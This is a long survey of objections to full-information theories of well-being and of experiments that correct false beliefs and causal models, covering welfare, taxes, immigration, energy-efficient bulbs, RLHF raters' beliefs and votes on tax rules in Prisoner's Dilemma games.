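Rosati's other objection would apply even if full information were possible. She holds that something can be good for a person only if it connects with what that person can care about. In Norlin's example, someone upsets their friends by freely pointing out the friends' faults. The adviser needs empathy to know how this feels to the friends, but the person may have none. The person may then be no more moved by the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would be on hearing that an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants them to order chocolate pie. Becoming fully informed might also make a person's character worse.

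Sarch (2010) examines five arguments that Rosati gives for this requirement and finds that none succeeds. Rosati objects that full-information theorists identify people with their current motives, when people may have ideals that conflict with those motives. The thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* replies that we can count the ideals among the motives. Someone without empathy who wishes they were kinder would then have a reason of their own to listen to an empathetic adviser, though someone without that wish would not.

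Norlin's most useful point is that Rosati's arguments apply only to *full* information. Rosati refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information, and Norlin thinks she might accept an account that required only what a person is capable of knowing. That requirement is close to the one for an informed preference. Patient A, who overestimates the chance that a cold is bacterial, would still be much the same person after learning the right figure.

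### Wording and vividness

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and that the choice among them can affect what a person wants. Suppose one doctor tells Patient A that nineteen in twenty colds like A's are viral, while another says that one in twenty is bacterial and that this could be the one. Both have stated the same chance, but A might go home after the first remark and ask for the drug after the second. If Velleman is right, "what A would want if A knew the facts" has no definite answer until someone specifies how A would represent those facts.

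Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), adds that vivid attention to true facts can distort a desire. Suppose a patient does have a bacterial infection, and the drug is worth 10 − 2 = +8 to them. If they spend an evening picturing the nausea in detail, its weight may rise from 2 to 12, and the drug will then seem worth −2, even though every belief involved is true. This is a particular problem for Brandt, whose cognitive psychotherapy consists of vivid and repeated attention to the facts.

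Adrian Piper similarly argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that repetition of this kind could weaken many desires, whatever their merits. Brandt's answer was that a desire is irrational only to the extent that the repetitions would *actually* diminish it. Piper replies that this is no restriction, because what a therapy would actually do to someone who never has it is still hypothetical.

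In the patient's case, we can tell that the evening of brooding did harm, because the nausea will arrive and turn out to be a 2 rather than a 12. Other cases can't be checked this way. Someone who gives up meat after watching a film about a slaughterhouse may have seen something important for the first time, or may just have been disgusted, and none of their later experiences will show which.

### What an adviser could justify

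Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, sets these problems aside and asks how Railton's adviser would decide what to want for the person advised. Having wishes about someone is not enough, since John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often only because John would benefit. We might require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and Railton introduced the adviser to explain what "good for someone" means.

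Shemmer's solution is to require advice that the person could reasonably accept. The person need not understand the justification, but someone they have good reason to trust must be able to understand it in principle. If a man is about to drink petrol that he thinks is gin, the advice not to drink it easily meets this requirement, because anyone could test the liquid and the man already wants to stay alive.

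The adviser has a harder time recommending a new taste. Shemmer imagines someone who has eaten only chocolate ice cream and whose adviser has tried vanilla and preferred it. Tasting vanilla *caused* the adviser's preference, but it isn't a reason the chocolate eater can connect to anything they already want. In another example, a man in the mood for an action film sees the latest Bond film and has a terrible time, although it is a good action film. He would have loved a drama. His adviser knows this, but no information the man could have had before the film would have made it rational for him to change his mind. The adviser therefore couldn't reasonably have wanted him to want the drama, although it seems obvious that the drama would have been better for him. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either this analysis of well-being or our intuitions about such cases.

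The requirement seems too strict as a rule for real advice. If a friend's last ten recommendations were all good, it is reasonable to accept the eleventh without an explanation. Shemmer could reply that this relies on the man's general wish to enjoy himself, and that enjoyment is one of the things a desire-based theory was meant to explain. That reply is fair if the goal is to define well-being, but it isn't a problem for someone who is only choosing a film.

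According to Shemmer, someone who keeps the analysis and gives up the intuitions must accept that a person's good depends on their current stable desires and publicly available information. An adviser working from these can correct false beliefs and wrong causal models but can add almost nothing about ends.

### Counting actual desires instead

Heathwood does without the adviser. In his 2005 paper he defends a theory that counts people's actual intrinsic desires, with no idealisation. Satisfying one is good for the person in proportion to its intensity, and frustrating one is bad in the same proportion. If s stands for the intensity of each satisfied desire and f for that of each frustrated one, the welfare in a life is

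W = Σs − Σf.

A desire counts as satisfied only while the person both has it and has what they want. Instrumental desires don't enter the sum.

The usual objection is that people want things that are bad for them. In one of Heathwood's examples, a thirsty person wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. If the thirst has an intensity of 3 and the resulting illness would frustrate desires with a total intensity of 20, drinking gives W = 3 − 20 = −17, and staying thirsty gives −3. As with the cherry pie and the unsuspected allergy, satisfying the desire is good in itself but bad overall. To show that it is good in itself, Heathwood compares the two lives only up to a few minutes after the drink, before any illness begins, and the life with the drink is clearly better over that period. The false belief led to a bad choice of river, but the desire to quench the thirst was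 not itself a mistake.

He treats weakness of will the same way. Someone who knows they need dental work but skips it to avoid the drill will frustrate more of their desires later, through toothache and meals they can't eat. If they were going to die just after the appointment anyway, it would be better for them to skip it.

The theory handles the antibiotics patients well. Patient A's wish for the drug is instrumental, so it does not count. If the cold is viral, taking the drug frustrates A's wish to avoid nausea and does not help A get well, for a total of −2. If it is bacterial, the total is +8. With a 5 per cent chance of bacteria, the average is −1.5, which is also the figure A would reach after correction. Patient B, who thinks antibiotics cure most viruses, gets the same result. So does Patient C, who forgot about the side effects, because the nausea frustrates one of C's desires when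 it comes. Patient D hardly minds nausea, and for D the drug averages +0.2. C and D look alike to a doctor when they ask for the drug, but they differ in how much they dislike the nausea while they have it. Whoever assesses these choices still has to know what antibiotics do, but does not have to imagine any of the patients knowing it.

The two approaches disagree about intrinsic desires that longer thought would remove. Suppose Ruth wants, for its own sake, to beat a colleague to a prize, with an intensity of 6. To win, she would have to give up evenings with friends, which she wants with an intensity of 4. She has all her facts right, but a weekend of thought would end her wish to win. On Heathwood's theory, winning is good for her if she never has that weekend (6 − 4 = +2), and bad for her if she thinks first and loses the wish (−4). A theorist who counts only what Ruth would want after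 careful deliberation gets −4 in both cases.

Heathwood accepts this kind of result in a similar example, about someone who buys a haircutting gadget after watching a late-night infomercial. If the buyer loses interest as soon as it arrives, the purchase did them no good, because the desire did not last. If they remain pleased with it, they are better off, and he sees no reason to discount the desire because of its origin. On this view, Ruth may do better not to think too much about the prize. That is uncomfortable, but discounting her wish also needs defending. Her weekend might have removed the wish through insight or just because she was tired, and either way she would have stopped wanting the prize.

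Heathwood says that the simple version of his theory is probably false because of desires about remote things, not because of defective desires. For example, someone may hope that a stranger they once met on a train will succeed, and never learn that the stranger did. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) still rejects idealisation but now doubts that only intrinsic desires count. A father who longs to see As on his son's report card seems to benefit when they arrive, even if he wants them only for what they will lead to. Heathwood now counts desires that involve genuine attraction to a thing, not just a disposition to pursue it. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, stays neutral on whether to exclude instrumental desires, partly because they are difficult to tell apart from intrinsic ones.

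This revision weakens the claim that false beliefs undermine only desires that don't matter. If Patient A longs for antibiotics and is delighted to get them, the delight may be a small benefit that exists only because of a mistake. The delight would have to be worth more than 1.5 to make the drug a good choice. That seems unlikely for most patients, since few find the pills themselves attractive.

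### Is there a hidden preference to find?

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) object to idealised preferences on psychological grounds. They argue that economists who try to correct people's choices for errors assume an "inner rational agent", a part of the person with well-informed, consistent preferences that mistakes keep from showing in behaviour. They see no general reason to think that such an agent exists. Suppose a cafeteria customer choosing between cake and fruit takes whichever is at the front of the counter. If the customer already knows everything about both, there is no error to correct, and perhaps no hidden ranking of the two.

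Fumagalli presents the objection as a dilemma. If people already have informed preferences, psychologists have not found them, but if these are only what people would prefer in imaginary circumstances, it is unclear why they matter to anyone's welfare now. Fumagalli quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that a self with radically different capacities "cannot judge my welfare", because it is someone else.

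Fumagalli replies first that nobody has to assume an inner agent. Conditions such as accurate information and transitivity are tests that preferences pass or fail, whatever psychological process produced them. This seems right for Patient A. We can calculate that the drug is worth −1.5 by A's own valuation without supposing that some part of A opposed antibiotics all along.

His second reply is that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to serve people better. Ill-informed preferences often defeat people's own goals, and inconsistent ones expose them to a guaranteed loss. Someone who prefers pie to ice cream, cake to pie, and ice cream to cake might pay 10p for each swap to a preferred dessert. After three swaps they have the dessert they started with and are 30p poorer. This loss gives them a reason to give up one of the three preferences, but doesn't determine which one.

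Fumagalli also points to a method by B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that does not require a complete ranking. Under this method, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the choice varies with something irrelevant, such as the layout of a counter, it is indeterminate which option is better, unless some of the choices rest on a demonstrable mistake about the options. The method therefore does not rank cake and fruit. This result is reasonable, but accepting it concedes a good deal to the critics, because the method does not involve searching for a hidden preference where none has shown up.

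Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson (2009) give preferences a smaller role, as evidence of what is good for people. On this evidential view, satisfying a preference is not what makes a person better off. The evidence is reliable when people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do so. Patient A is a good judge of how unpleasant a cold is but a poor judge of what will cure it, so we should trust A only on the first point. Enoch's watch analogy is awkward for subjectivists but fits the evidential view well, because it makes sense to improve an instrument that measures something independent of it.

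The condition that people be trying to benefit themselves also handles a case that better information can't. A patient with a bacterial infection might turn down a drug worth +8 to them because they want to slow the spread of antibiotic resistance. They have made no mistake, so their informed preference is against the drug, but it would be odd to conclude that going without it is better *for them*. On the evidential view, this preference isn't evidence about the patient's own good. But supporters of that view need at least a rough idea of what welfare is, apart from preferences, to say what the preferences are evidence of. Fumagalli's second reply may have some of the same problem. If informed preferences matter because satisfying them tends to bring "welfare-relevant payoffs", then perhaps the payoffs are what really matter.

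### Correcting facts and correcting deliberation

The objections threaten some corrections much more than others.

| Objection | What it makes doubtful | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel: nobody can know many lives from the inside | Complete knowledge of what unfamiliar lives are like | Knowledge of how to get things one already wants |
| Rosati: the informed self may be a stranger | Corrections that change what a person can care about | Corrections that leave character alone |
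| Velleman: the same facts have many representations | Any single "informed" reaction to the facts | The facts themselves |
| Gibbard: vivid attention can distort | Long or intense deliberation as a test of desires | Plain statements of fact |
| Shemmer: advice must be justifiable to the person | Advice based on tastes the person has yet to acquire | Advice about means, including causes |
| Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden: no inner rational agent | Deliberation as a way to uncover a consistent ranking | Correction of demonstrable mistakes |

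None of the six objections is a good reason to withhold from Patient A how rarely colds are bacterial, or from Patient B what antibiotics act on. Both patients already want to get well, and a mistaken correction could be discovered. A test or a better study may show that the doctor has the chance of bacteria wrong. Causal claims are usually harder to check, because nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient without the drug, but a trial can compare similar patients with and without it. By contrast, it is hard to say what evidence could show that a month of reflection had led someone to drop the wrong one of two conflicting ambitions.

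Correcting facts is therefore usually safer, but the wording of a fact can push a person one way or the other, as it did with A's two doctors. For instrumental desires, a remedy is to calculate the option's value from the patient's own figures, which gives −1.5 with either wording. Facts can also change what people want for its own sake. One of Shemmer's characters is a bigot whose adviser has spent two weeks on an island with a gay man and come to respect gay people. The adviser has learned something true, but the bigot would conclude that the adviser had lost his mind.

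Some corrections of deliberation are as safe as any correction of fact. Patient C already knows about the side effects and dislikes them, and would accept a reminder at once. Ruth's case is different, because her present wants don't settle whether she should keep her wish to win. A useful test is whether the person, with their present values, would recognise the correction as one. The corrections for A, B and C would all pass. The test's caution has a drawback, since the correction for Shemmer's filmgoer would fail, and the filmgoer would go to the Bond film. But when a correction fails, it seems better to give the person time to think, and then see what they want, than to guess what a more thoughtful version of them would have chosen.

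## Experiments that correct false beliefs

The most direct way to find out what people would want without a false belief is to correct the belief and ask them. In a typical information experiment, researchers ask people to estimate something, such as the share of the budget that goes on foreign aid. They then give the true figure to a randomly chosen half of the sample and ask everyone what the government should do. Random selection should make the two halves alike in other ways, so if their preferences differ by more than chance would explain, the information caused the difference.

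### Two links to test

A fact can change what people want only if they believe it and their preference depends on it. Suppose the information changes the average belief by ΔB and the average preference by ΔP. If it affects the preference only through that belief, then roughly

ΔP = β × ΔB,

where β is how far the preference moves for each unit of change in the belief. If ΔP is zero, either ΔB is zero because people ignored the figure, or β is zero because they accepted it and it made no difference to them. In the second case, their present preference is already their informed one as far as this fact goes. In the first, we have learned nothing about what they would want if they believed the truth. Researchers can tell the two apart only by measuring the belief again after giving the information.

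A crude measure of preference can also hide the effect of correcting a belief. To a patient who makes both A's and B's mistakes, the drug looks worth +7.2. If the patient accepts the true chance of bacteria, the value drops to +4.2, but the patient still asks for the drug. A doctor who recorded only requests could not distinguish this patient from one who didn't believe the correction.

Guessing may itself affect later answers, for example by making people think about the size of a problem. Some studies therefore include one group that guesses but isn't given the correct information, and another that neither guesses nor receives it.

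### Uninformed and misinformed

In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens used a national survey to test how hearing specific facts affected Americans' policy preferences. People who heard that crime had been falling were less keen to spend more on prisons, and people who heard that foreign aid took less than one per cent of the federal budget were less keen to cut it. The facts had the most effect on people who knew most about politics in general. Gilens suggests that general knowledge helps people see what a new fact implies for a policy. His results also suggest that general knowledge is a poor proxy for knowledge of specific facts, which is a problem for regression estimates that use it that way.

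In *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) give a reason why facts might often have less effect than this. They distinguish uninformed people, who have no belief about a matter, from misinformed people, who firmly believe something false. An uninformed person who learns a fact only has to remember it, while a misinformed person also has to give up their false belief.

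In their telephone survey of 1,160 Illinois residents, one group of about 300 took a multiple-choice quiz on six facts about welfare. Only 3 per cent got more than half the answers right. Ninety per cent were wrong about welfare's share of the federal budget, which was about 1 per cent. On every question, a majority felt very or fairly confident of their answer, and on most questions the people whose answers were furthest from the truth were the most confident. Of those who correctly said that 7 per cent of families were on welfare, 47 per cent were confident, compared with 74 per cent of those who said 25 per cent.

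An interviewer told a second group the six facts, under the pretence of asking whether people had heard them before. A third group got neither the quiz nor the facts. The second and third groups had almost the same views on cutting welfare and on limiting it to two years. The estimated difference was 0.05, less than its standard error of 0.08. Kuklinski and colleagues did not check what the second group believed afterwards, so these people may not have taken in the facts, or may have taken them in without changing their views on welfare.

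A small follow-up with students at Iowa State University had a different result. The students estimated the percentage of the national budget that went on welfare, then gave the percentage they thought should go on it. Nearly all of them overestimated (the most common guess was 16 per cent), and most wanted a share below their guess but above the true figure. Among the 32 students who learned nothing more, the gap between the two answers strongly predicted support for cuts. Students with a gap of 20 percentage points favoured cuts by about four points more on a nine-point scale than students with a gap of 1. The other 34 students learned the true figure straight away. Their gaps predicted little, and as a group they were more supportive of welfare spending than the first 32.

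The order of the questions may explain why this correction worked. The students stated a preference that applied whatever the facts were, and only then learned the facts. Someone who has just said that welfare should get 5 per cent of the budget can't easily object that 1 per cent is too much. But the sample is tiny, and some of the students may just have wanted to look consistent.

### Inequality and the estate tax

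In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) gave people much more information. About 4,000 Americans took part online, and half of them saw where their household stood in the income distribution, what they would have earned if growth since 1980 had been shared equally, how top tax rates had moved with economic growth, and how few estates pay the estate tax (about one in a thousand).

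| | Without the information | Change with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a "very serious problem" | 29% | +10 points |
| Raise income tax on millionaires | 74% | +5 points |
| Preferred average tax rate for the richest 1% | 30% | +1 point |
| Raise the minimum wage | 69% | +3 points |
| Raise the estate tax | 17% | +36 points |
| Trust the government most or all of the time | 16% | −3 points |

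People became much more worried about inequality but hardly changed their minds about what to do about it, except on the estate tax. The researchers think the estate tax was an exception because people were so badly wrong about who pays it. In a separate survey, about half of Americans thought most families pay the tax.

They then tested this with 1,777 new participants and measured both links. One group read four dry sentences about who pays the tax. This raised the share who knew the answer by 38 points, from 12 per cent, and raised support for a higher estate tax by 11 points. Dividing 11 by 38 gives a β of about 0.3, so roughly three people changed their minds for every ten who learned the fact. Another group saw the original slide, which also had a picture of a mansion and a remark about levelling the playing field. This raised the share who knew the answer by slightly less, 32 points,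 but raised support by 29 points. The same division gives 0.9, which would mean nine in ten of those who learned the fact switched sides. It seems more likely that the mansion and the remark persuaded some people directly. (Both ratios may be too high, because someone whose guess moved from 60 per cent to 1 per cent still counted as wrong, despite being much better informed.) The 11 points are therefore a better estimate than the 36 of the effect of correcting the false belief alone.

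The larger experiment has a related weakness as a guide to informed preferences. The researchers wanted to know whether anything would move opinion, so they chose facts they expected to increase support for redistribution. The slide on growth showed that incomes had grown faster in the decades with high top tax rates. That is only a correlation, as they acknowledge, and someone who concluded that high taxes cause growth may have replaced one wrong causal model with another. The sample was also younger and more liberal than the country. In the informed group, 20 per cent dropped out, against 9 per cent of the others, although those who finished were similar in their politics.

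### How many immigrants there are

Many people greatly overestimate the number of immigrants in their country. In one survey, Americans put the foreign-born at 28 per cent of the population when the true figure was 12 per cent. People with higher estimates also tend to be more hostile to immigration, so correcting the number might soften their views. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments over 11 years that tested this.

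The first link held, at least in part. Sides, describing the work for the politics site Good Authority, reports an experiment in which people gave estimates before and after receiving the information. The estimates fell by six points among people who only read the true figure, and by 11 among people whose own guess the researchers had explicitly corrected. If these people started near 28 per cent, a good part of the error remained.

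The experiments found little effect at the second link. A draft by Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016) describes four surveys that asked non-Hispanic Americans about legal immigration on a scale from 1 (increase it a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot). In 2006, people who guessed and then got the correct figure were 0.24 more restrictive than people who only guessed. In 2008, people who read the figure without guessing were 0.29 less restrictive. Either result alone would have looked like a finding. The researchers suspected that correcting people made them defend their views more strongly, so in 2010 they tried both methods in two surveys with 1,863 respondents in total. Reading the figure moved people 0.10 towards restriction, with a standard error of 0.07. This gives a 95 per cent interval from about −0.04 to +0.24, so if reading the figure made people less restrictive at all, the effect was probably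 very small.

The correction did not have the most effect on those who exaggerated most, as it should have if exaggerated numbers were behind people's opposition. Giving people the figure for their own neighbourhood or for unauthorised immigrants didn't help either. On average, people put unauthorised immigrants' share of the population at 21 per cent, when the best estimate was about 3 per cent.

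More recent findings are similar. The working paper *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* describes the effects in earlier immigration experiments as muted, with one notable exception. In the 2026 version, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave report another muted effect from correcting Americans' beliefs about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare.

Other facts about immigrants may matter more than their number. *Does Information Change Attitudes Towards Immigrants?* finds corrections about immigrants' characteristics more promising, and *Immigration Is Difficult* makes a similar case for explaining how hard it is to immigrate legally. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *How a single detail about Trump radically changes partisan views on immigration*, some respondents were told that newly arriving immigrants favoured Donald Trump, and about 62 per cent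 of them then expected these immigrants to vote Republican. On a ten-point scale, Republicans' support for more immigration was 4.3 in this group against 3.0 in the control group, and Democrats' support was 4.4 against 5.3. The experiment shifted a belief without necessarily making it more accurate, so it doesn't show what informed people would want. But it does show that views on immigration can depend heavily on what people believe about immigrants, even if beliefs about their number hardly matter.

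The effect of a correction depends mostly on which belief researchers correct, so a single average for all corrections would be misleading. Correcting beliefs about the number of immigrants has almost no effect on policy preferences. In the inequality experiment, support for most of the policies changed by 1 to 5 points, but a few dry sentences about the estate tax changed support for it by 11 points.

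### Light bulbs and self-driving cars

Beliefs should matter more when a preference is plainly instrumental, as with the patients' antibiotics. Few people, for example, want a particular light bulb for its own sake. In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) ran two randomised experiments on the choice between traditional incandescent bulbs and energy-efficient ones, which cost more to buy but less to run. In one, people made choices at various prices, learned about the running costs, and chose again.

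This design measures the effect of a false belief in money. If a shopper would pay $1 extra for the efficient bulb before the information and $3 extra afterwards, the false belief
 had lowered what they would pay by $2. The design also detects changes that are too small to alter the choice at the shop's prices. On average, people would pay more for the efficient bulb once they had the information, but responses varied a lot. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, many participants still preferred incandescents. The best subsidy for efficient bulbs came to $3 each, while a ban on incandescents would have done more harm than good. A subsidy moves uninformed shoppers towards what they would buy if they knew the costs, whereas a ban also overrides people who know the costs and still prefer incandescents. Like Patient D, who hardly minds the side effects,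 these people are not making a mistake.

People's preferences about how a machine behaves can depend on what they believe it can do. Developers often train AI systems by showing people pairs of behaviours and rewarding the system for the kind people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The short road is better if the car steers perfectly, but much worse if it sometimes swerves. Someone who wrongly believes the car steers perfectly will prefer the short road, and their feedback may train the car to take it and go over the edge.

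To see whether such beliefs affect real ratings, they had people compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, both videos showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. People who had seen the crashes wrote less favourably about the car's skills, and then chose cautious driving more often than people who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crashes would be about 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious.

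Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing, and each group had only 46 people after the researchers excluded many of the original 259, mostly for failing attention checks. The videos also primed people with a good or bad impression rather than correcting a known error. The experiment is therefore better evidence that beliefs about ability influence ratings than that raters are usually mistaken. Dandekar and colleagues propose a remedy closer to a correction, in which raters see a representative sample of what the system currently does before being asked what they prefer.

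### Why preferences often stay put

When a preference doesn't change after a correction, people may not have believed the correction. Researchers can check by asking for the belief again, ideally with a small payment for accuracy to encourage honest answers. People may also believe a correction only partly, as they probably did with the number of immigrants. A patient whose estimate falls from 80 per cent to 40 per cent has learned something, but the drug still looks worth +2 to them.

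If people did believe the correction, the original belief may have been a rationalisation of an attitude they already held. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *The Impact of Policy Misinformation*, a researcher on political misperceptions gives the example of the false claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. People's dislike of Obama came first, and made them more likely to come across the claim and to believe it. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that, similarly, people who dislike immigration may overestimate the number of immigrants because a high number fits their attitude. To test for this, researchers can try to change people's attitudes and then measure their beliefs. They could, for example, have half the sample read a sympathetic story about one immigrant family, with no statistics in it, and then ask everyone how many immigrants there are. If the story lowers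 people's estimates, their attitudes at least partly shape their beliefs.

Preferences can also rest on values that don't depend on the fact being corrected. Someone who thinks that rich countries have a duty to take in refugees may think so whether immigrants are 12 per cent of the population or 28. In an ordinary information experiment, this person looks just like someone who is rationalising, because in both cases the belief changes and the preference doesn't. Researchers can tell the two apart by asking people, before the correction, what they would want if the figure were 10, 20 or 30 per cent. People whose preference rests on values will give the same answer each time. If someone says that they would relax about immigration at 12 per cent, accepts that the figure is 12 per cent, and still doesn't relax, the number wasn't the real reason for their preference. Rovelo and colleagues' subtitle,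 *Motivated Reasoning and Shifting Goalposts*, describes this pattern. The Iowa State students answered a simple version of such a question when they said how much welfare ought to get, and perhaps that made it harder for them to change their standard afterwards.

Kuziemko and colleagues suspected that people who worry about inequality don't ask the government to reduce it because they don't trust the government. They asked some participants questions that brought lobbyists and self-serving politicians to mind. Trust in government fell by about 6 percentage points from 12 per cent, and support for food stamps, public housing and aid to the poor fell as well. Support for the minimum wage, which doesn't require the government to handle any money, did not change. In another experiment, they showed people how hard it is to live on a low income and what food stamps and the minimum wage do for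 low-income families. This raised support for most of the programmes, whereas a similar earlier appeal that didn't mention the programmes had little effect.

An experiment with four groups is the best way to find obstacles of this kind. One group gets the first correction, one gets the second, one gets both and one gets neither. The experiment would identify patients with both A's and C's errors, because they stop asking for the drug only after both corrections.

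Finally, the effect may fade. A month after the inequality experiment, Kuziemko and colleagues invited 1,039 of the participants to answer the questions again, and 145 did. Among these 145, the information had at first raised support for a higher estate tax by 34 points, and a month later the difference was 20. In their introduction, Kuziemko and colleagues call the effect "virtually unchanged". That overstates how well it lasted, though a 20-point effect is still large. They also cite a Dutch experiment on economic aid to Bulgaria and Romania, in which the effect of information was still there after one week but no longer significant after two.

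A follow-up should ask about the belief as well as the preference. If both have reverted, people have probably forgotten the fact, and what they wanted while they remembered it is the better guide to their informed preference. If they still know the fact but have returned to their old preference, they may have changed their answer at first only to be polite to the researcher, or they may have decided after a month's thought that the fact mattered less than it first seemed.

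## Experiments on wrong causal models

Correcting a single fact about the infection does little for Patient B, who thinks antibiotics cure most viruses. Similarly, voters may know exactly how high a tax is and still be wrong about what raising it would do.

To isolate a wrong causal model, researchers have to give people all the relevant facts about their present situation, so that any remaining mistake is one of prediction. They also have to know what the policy would do. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2017), in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects*, argue that the settings of government policies are so complex that it is almost impossible to show that a vote rests on a bad prediction. They therefore asked students to vote on the rules of a game simple enough for the right answer to be clear.

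### Two games

In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with these payoffs in points (yours first):

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 9, 9 | 3, 11 |
| You defect | 11, 3 | 5, 5 |

Defecting earns you 2 points more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, each gets 5 points, and if both cooperate, each gets 9.

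The second game, which Dal Bó and colleagues call the Harmony Game, adds a tax of 1 point on cooperating and 4 points on defecting:

| Harmony Game | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 8, 8 | 2, 7 |
| You defect | 7, 2 | 1, 1 |

The tax lowers every payoff, and neither player gets the revenue. But cooperating now earns you 1 point more than defecting, whatever the other player does, so both players should cooperate and get 8. Each is then 3 points better off than when both defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This gain has three parts:

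- The direct effect is −4. If both players went on defecting, you would get 1 instead of 5.
- Your own adjustment adds 1. By switching to cooperation, you would get 2 instead of 1.
- The other player's adjustment adds 6. If they switched as well, you would get 8 instead of 2.

The total is −4 + 1 + 6 = 3. The two adjustments are equilibrium effects, the results of a policy that come from people changing their behaviour in response to it. A voter who sees only the direct effect expects to lose 4 points, and a voter who also foresees their own adjustment still expects to lose 3. Only voters who expect other people to change their behaviour think the tax is worthwhile.

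Not everyone has to change, though. Suppose that you would defect without the tax and cooperate with it, and let d be the increase in the share of other players who cooperate. Your expected gain from the tax is then

G = 6d − 3,

so you should vote for it if you expect cooperation to rise by more than 50 percentage points.

### What the voters got wrong

The main experiment had 768 students from the University of California, Berkeley, and Brown University. They played one of the games for five rounds, each time against someone different, and then joined new groups for five more. Before the second set of rounds, 528 of them voted on which game to play, with both sets of payoffs in front of them and no time limit. For the other 240, a computer chose the game at random, which gave the researchers a fair measure of how people behave in each game.

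The randomly assigned students who had started with the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated in 92 per cent of their choices in the Harmony Game and 16 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The difference of 76 percentage points is well above 50, so the tax was worth having in practice as well as in theory. Yet 53.6 per cent of the voters chose the Prisoner's Dilemma.

These voters knew the size of the tax and what each outcome was worth, but they mispredicted how people would behave. After voting, most of them estimated how often people would cooperate in each game and were paid for accuracy. Those who had started with the Prisoner's Dilemma expected cooperation rates to differ by 35 points on average, about half the true difference of 76 points. The formula gives G = −0.9 for a difference of 35 points and about +1.6 for the true difference. Students who voted for the Prisoner's Dilemma expected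 a difference of only about 20 points.

Dal Bó and colleagues also checked other explanations. If people had preferred the game they knew, those who started with the Harmony Game should have voted to keep it, but half voted to leave it. These students' instructions described the difference between the games as a subsidy, so a dislike of the word "tax" can't explain their votes either. Careless voting, which might arise because one vote rarely changes a majority decision, doesn't explain the results either. In some groups a randomly chosen member's vote decided for everyone, and 53 per cent of the students who started with the Prisoner's Dilemma under this rule still voted to keep it.

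Students underestimated cooperation in the Harmony Game, but they also overestimated it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which most of them had just played. The second error is closer to a false belief about how things are than to one about the effect of the tax. It distorts the forecast as much as the first, since every 10 points of overestimated cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma reduces the apparent gain from the tax by 0.6. Dal Bó and colleagues also estimate, though imprecisely, that about a third of voters failed to foresee that their *own* behaviour would change.

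### Changing the forecast

The students' forecasts were consistent with their votes, but people might have made up a forecast to justify a vote they had already cast. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 192 students, in which they directly changed the students' forecasts. Each student would play the later rounds against a computer that copied the cooperation rates of earlier players. The researchers fixed the student's own moves so that only the forecast of the computer's behaviour should matter.

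Before voting, half of the students saw results from earlier groups in which 50 per cent of players had cooperated in each game. The other half saw results from groups in which 17 per cent had cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 83 per cent in the Harmony Game. Both sets of results were real. Of the students who saw no difference between the games, 76 per cent voted for the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with just under 42 per cent of those who saw a large difference.

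This is good evidence that the forecasts caused the votes, because the researchers chose at random who saw what. But the drop of 34 points probably overstates what a correction would achieve. The students in the 76 per cent group had seen evidence that the tax changed nothing, which may have made their forecasts worse than if they had been left with their own beliefs. The students' forecasts also only partly reflected what they saw. Those who saw a difference of 66 points expected one of 36, and those who saw no difference expected one of 20. Some caution was reasonable, since the results came from only a few players.

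Experience also reduced support for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Among a separate group of 120 students who voted again before each of the last five rounds, the share choosing it fell from 51 to 28 per cent. Of those who still chose it at the end, about three quarters had already played the Harmony Game, and most of these had seen a difference in cooperation large enough to make the tax worthwhile. Like Patient B, these students kept a wrong causal model despite experience that counted against it.

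### Winning votes without correcting the model

Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, tested whether a reform can be made attractive to voters who are slow to learn how other people will respond to it. The voters, students in Valencia, all began with the same Prisoner's Dilemma, but different groups voted on different reforms. One was the tax from the earlier experiment. The others used what Ghidoni and colleagues call priority incentives, which give a prize to a player who cooperates while the other defects and fine the defector the same amount.

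| Your payoff | Prisoner's Dilemma | Tax | Tax with priority | Pure priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Only you cooperate | 3 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Only you defect | 11 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Both defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
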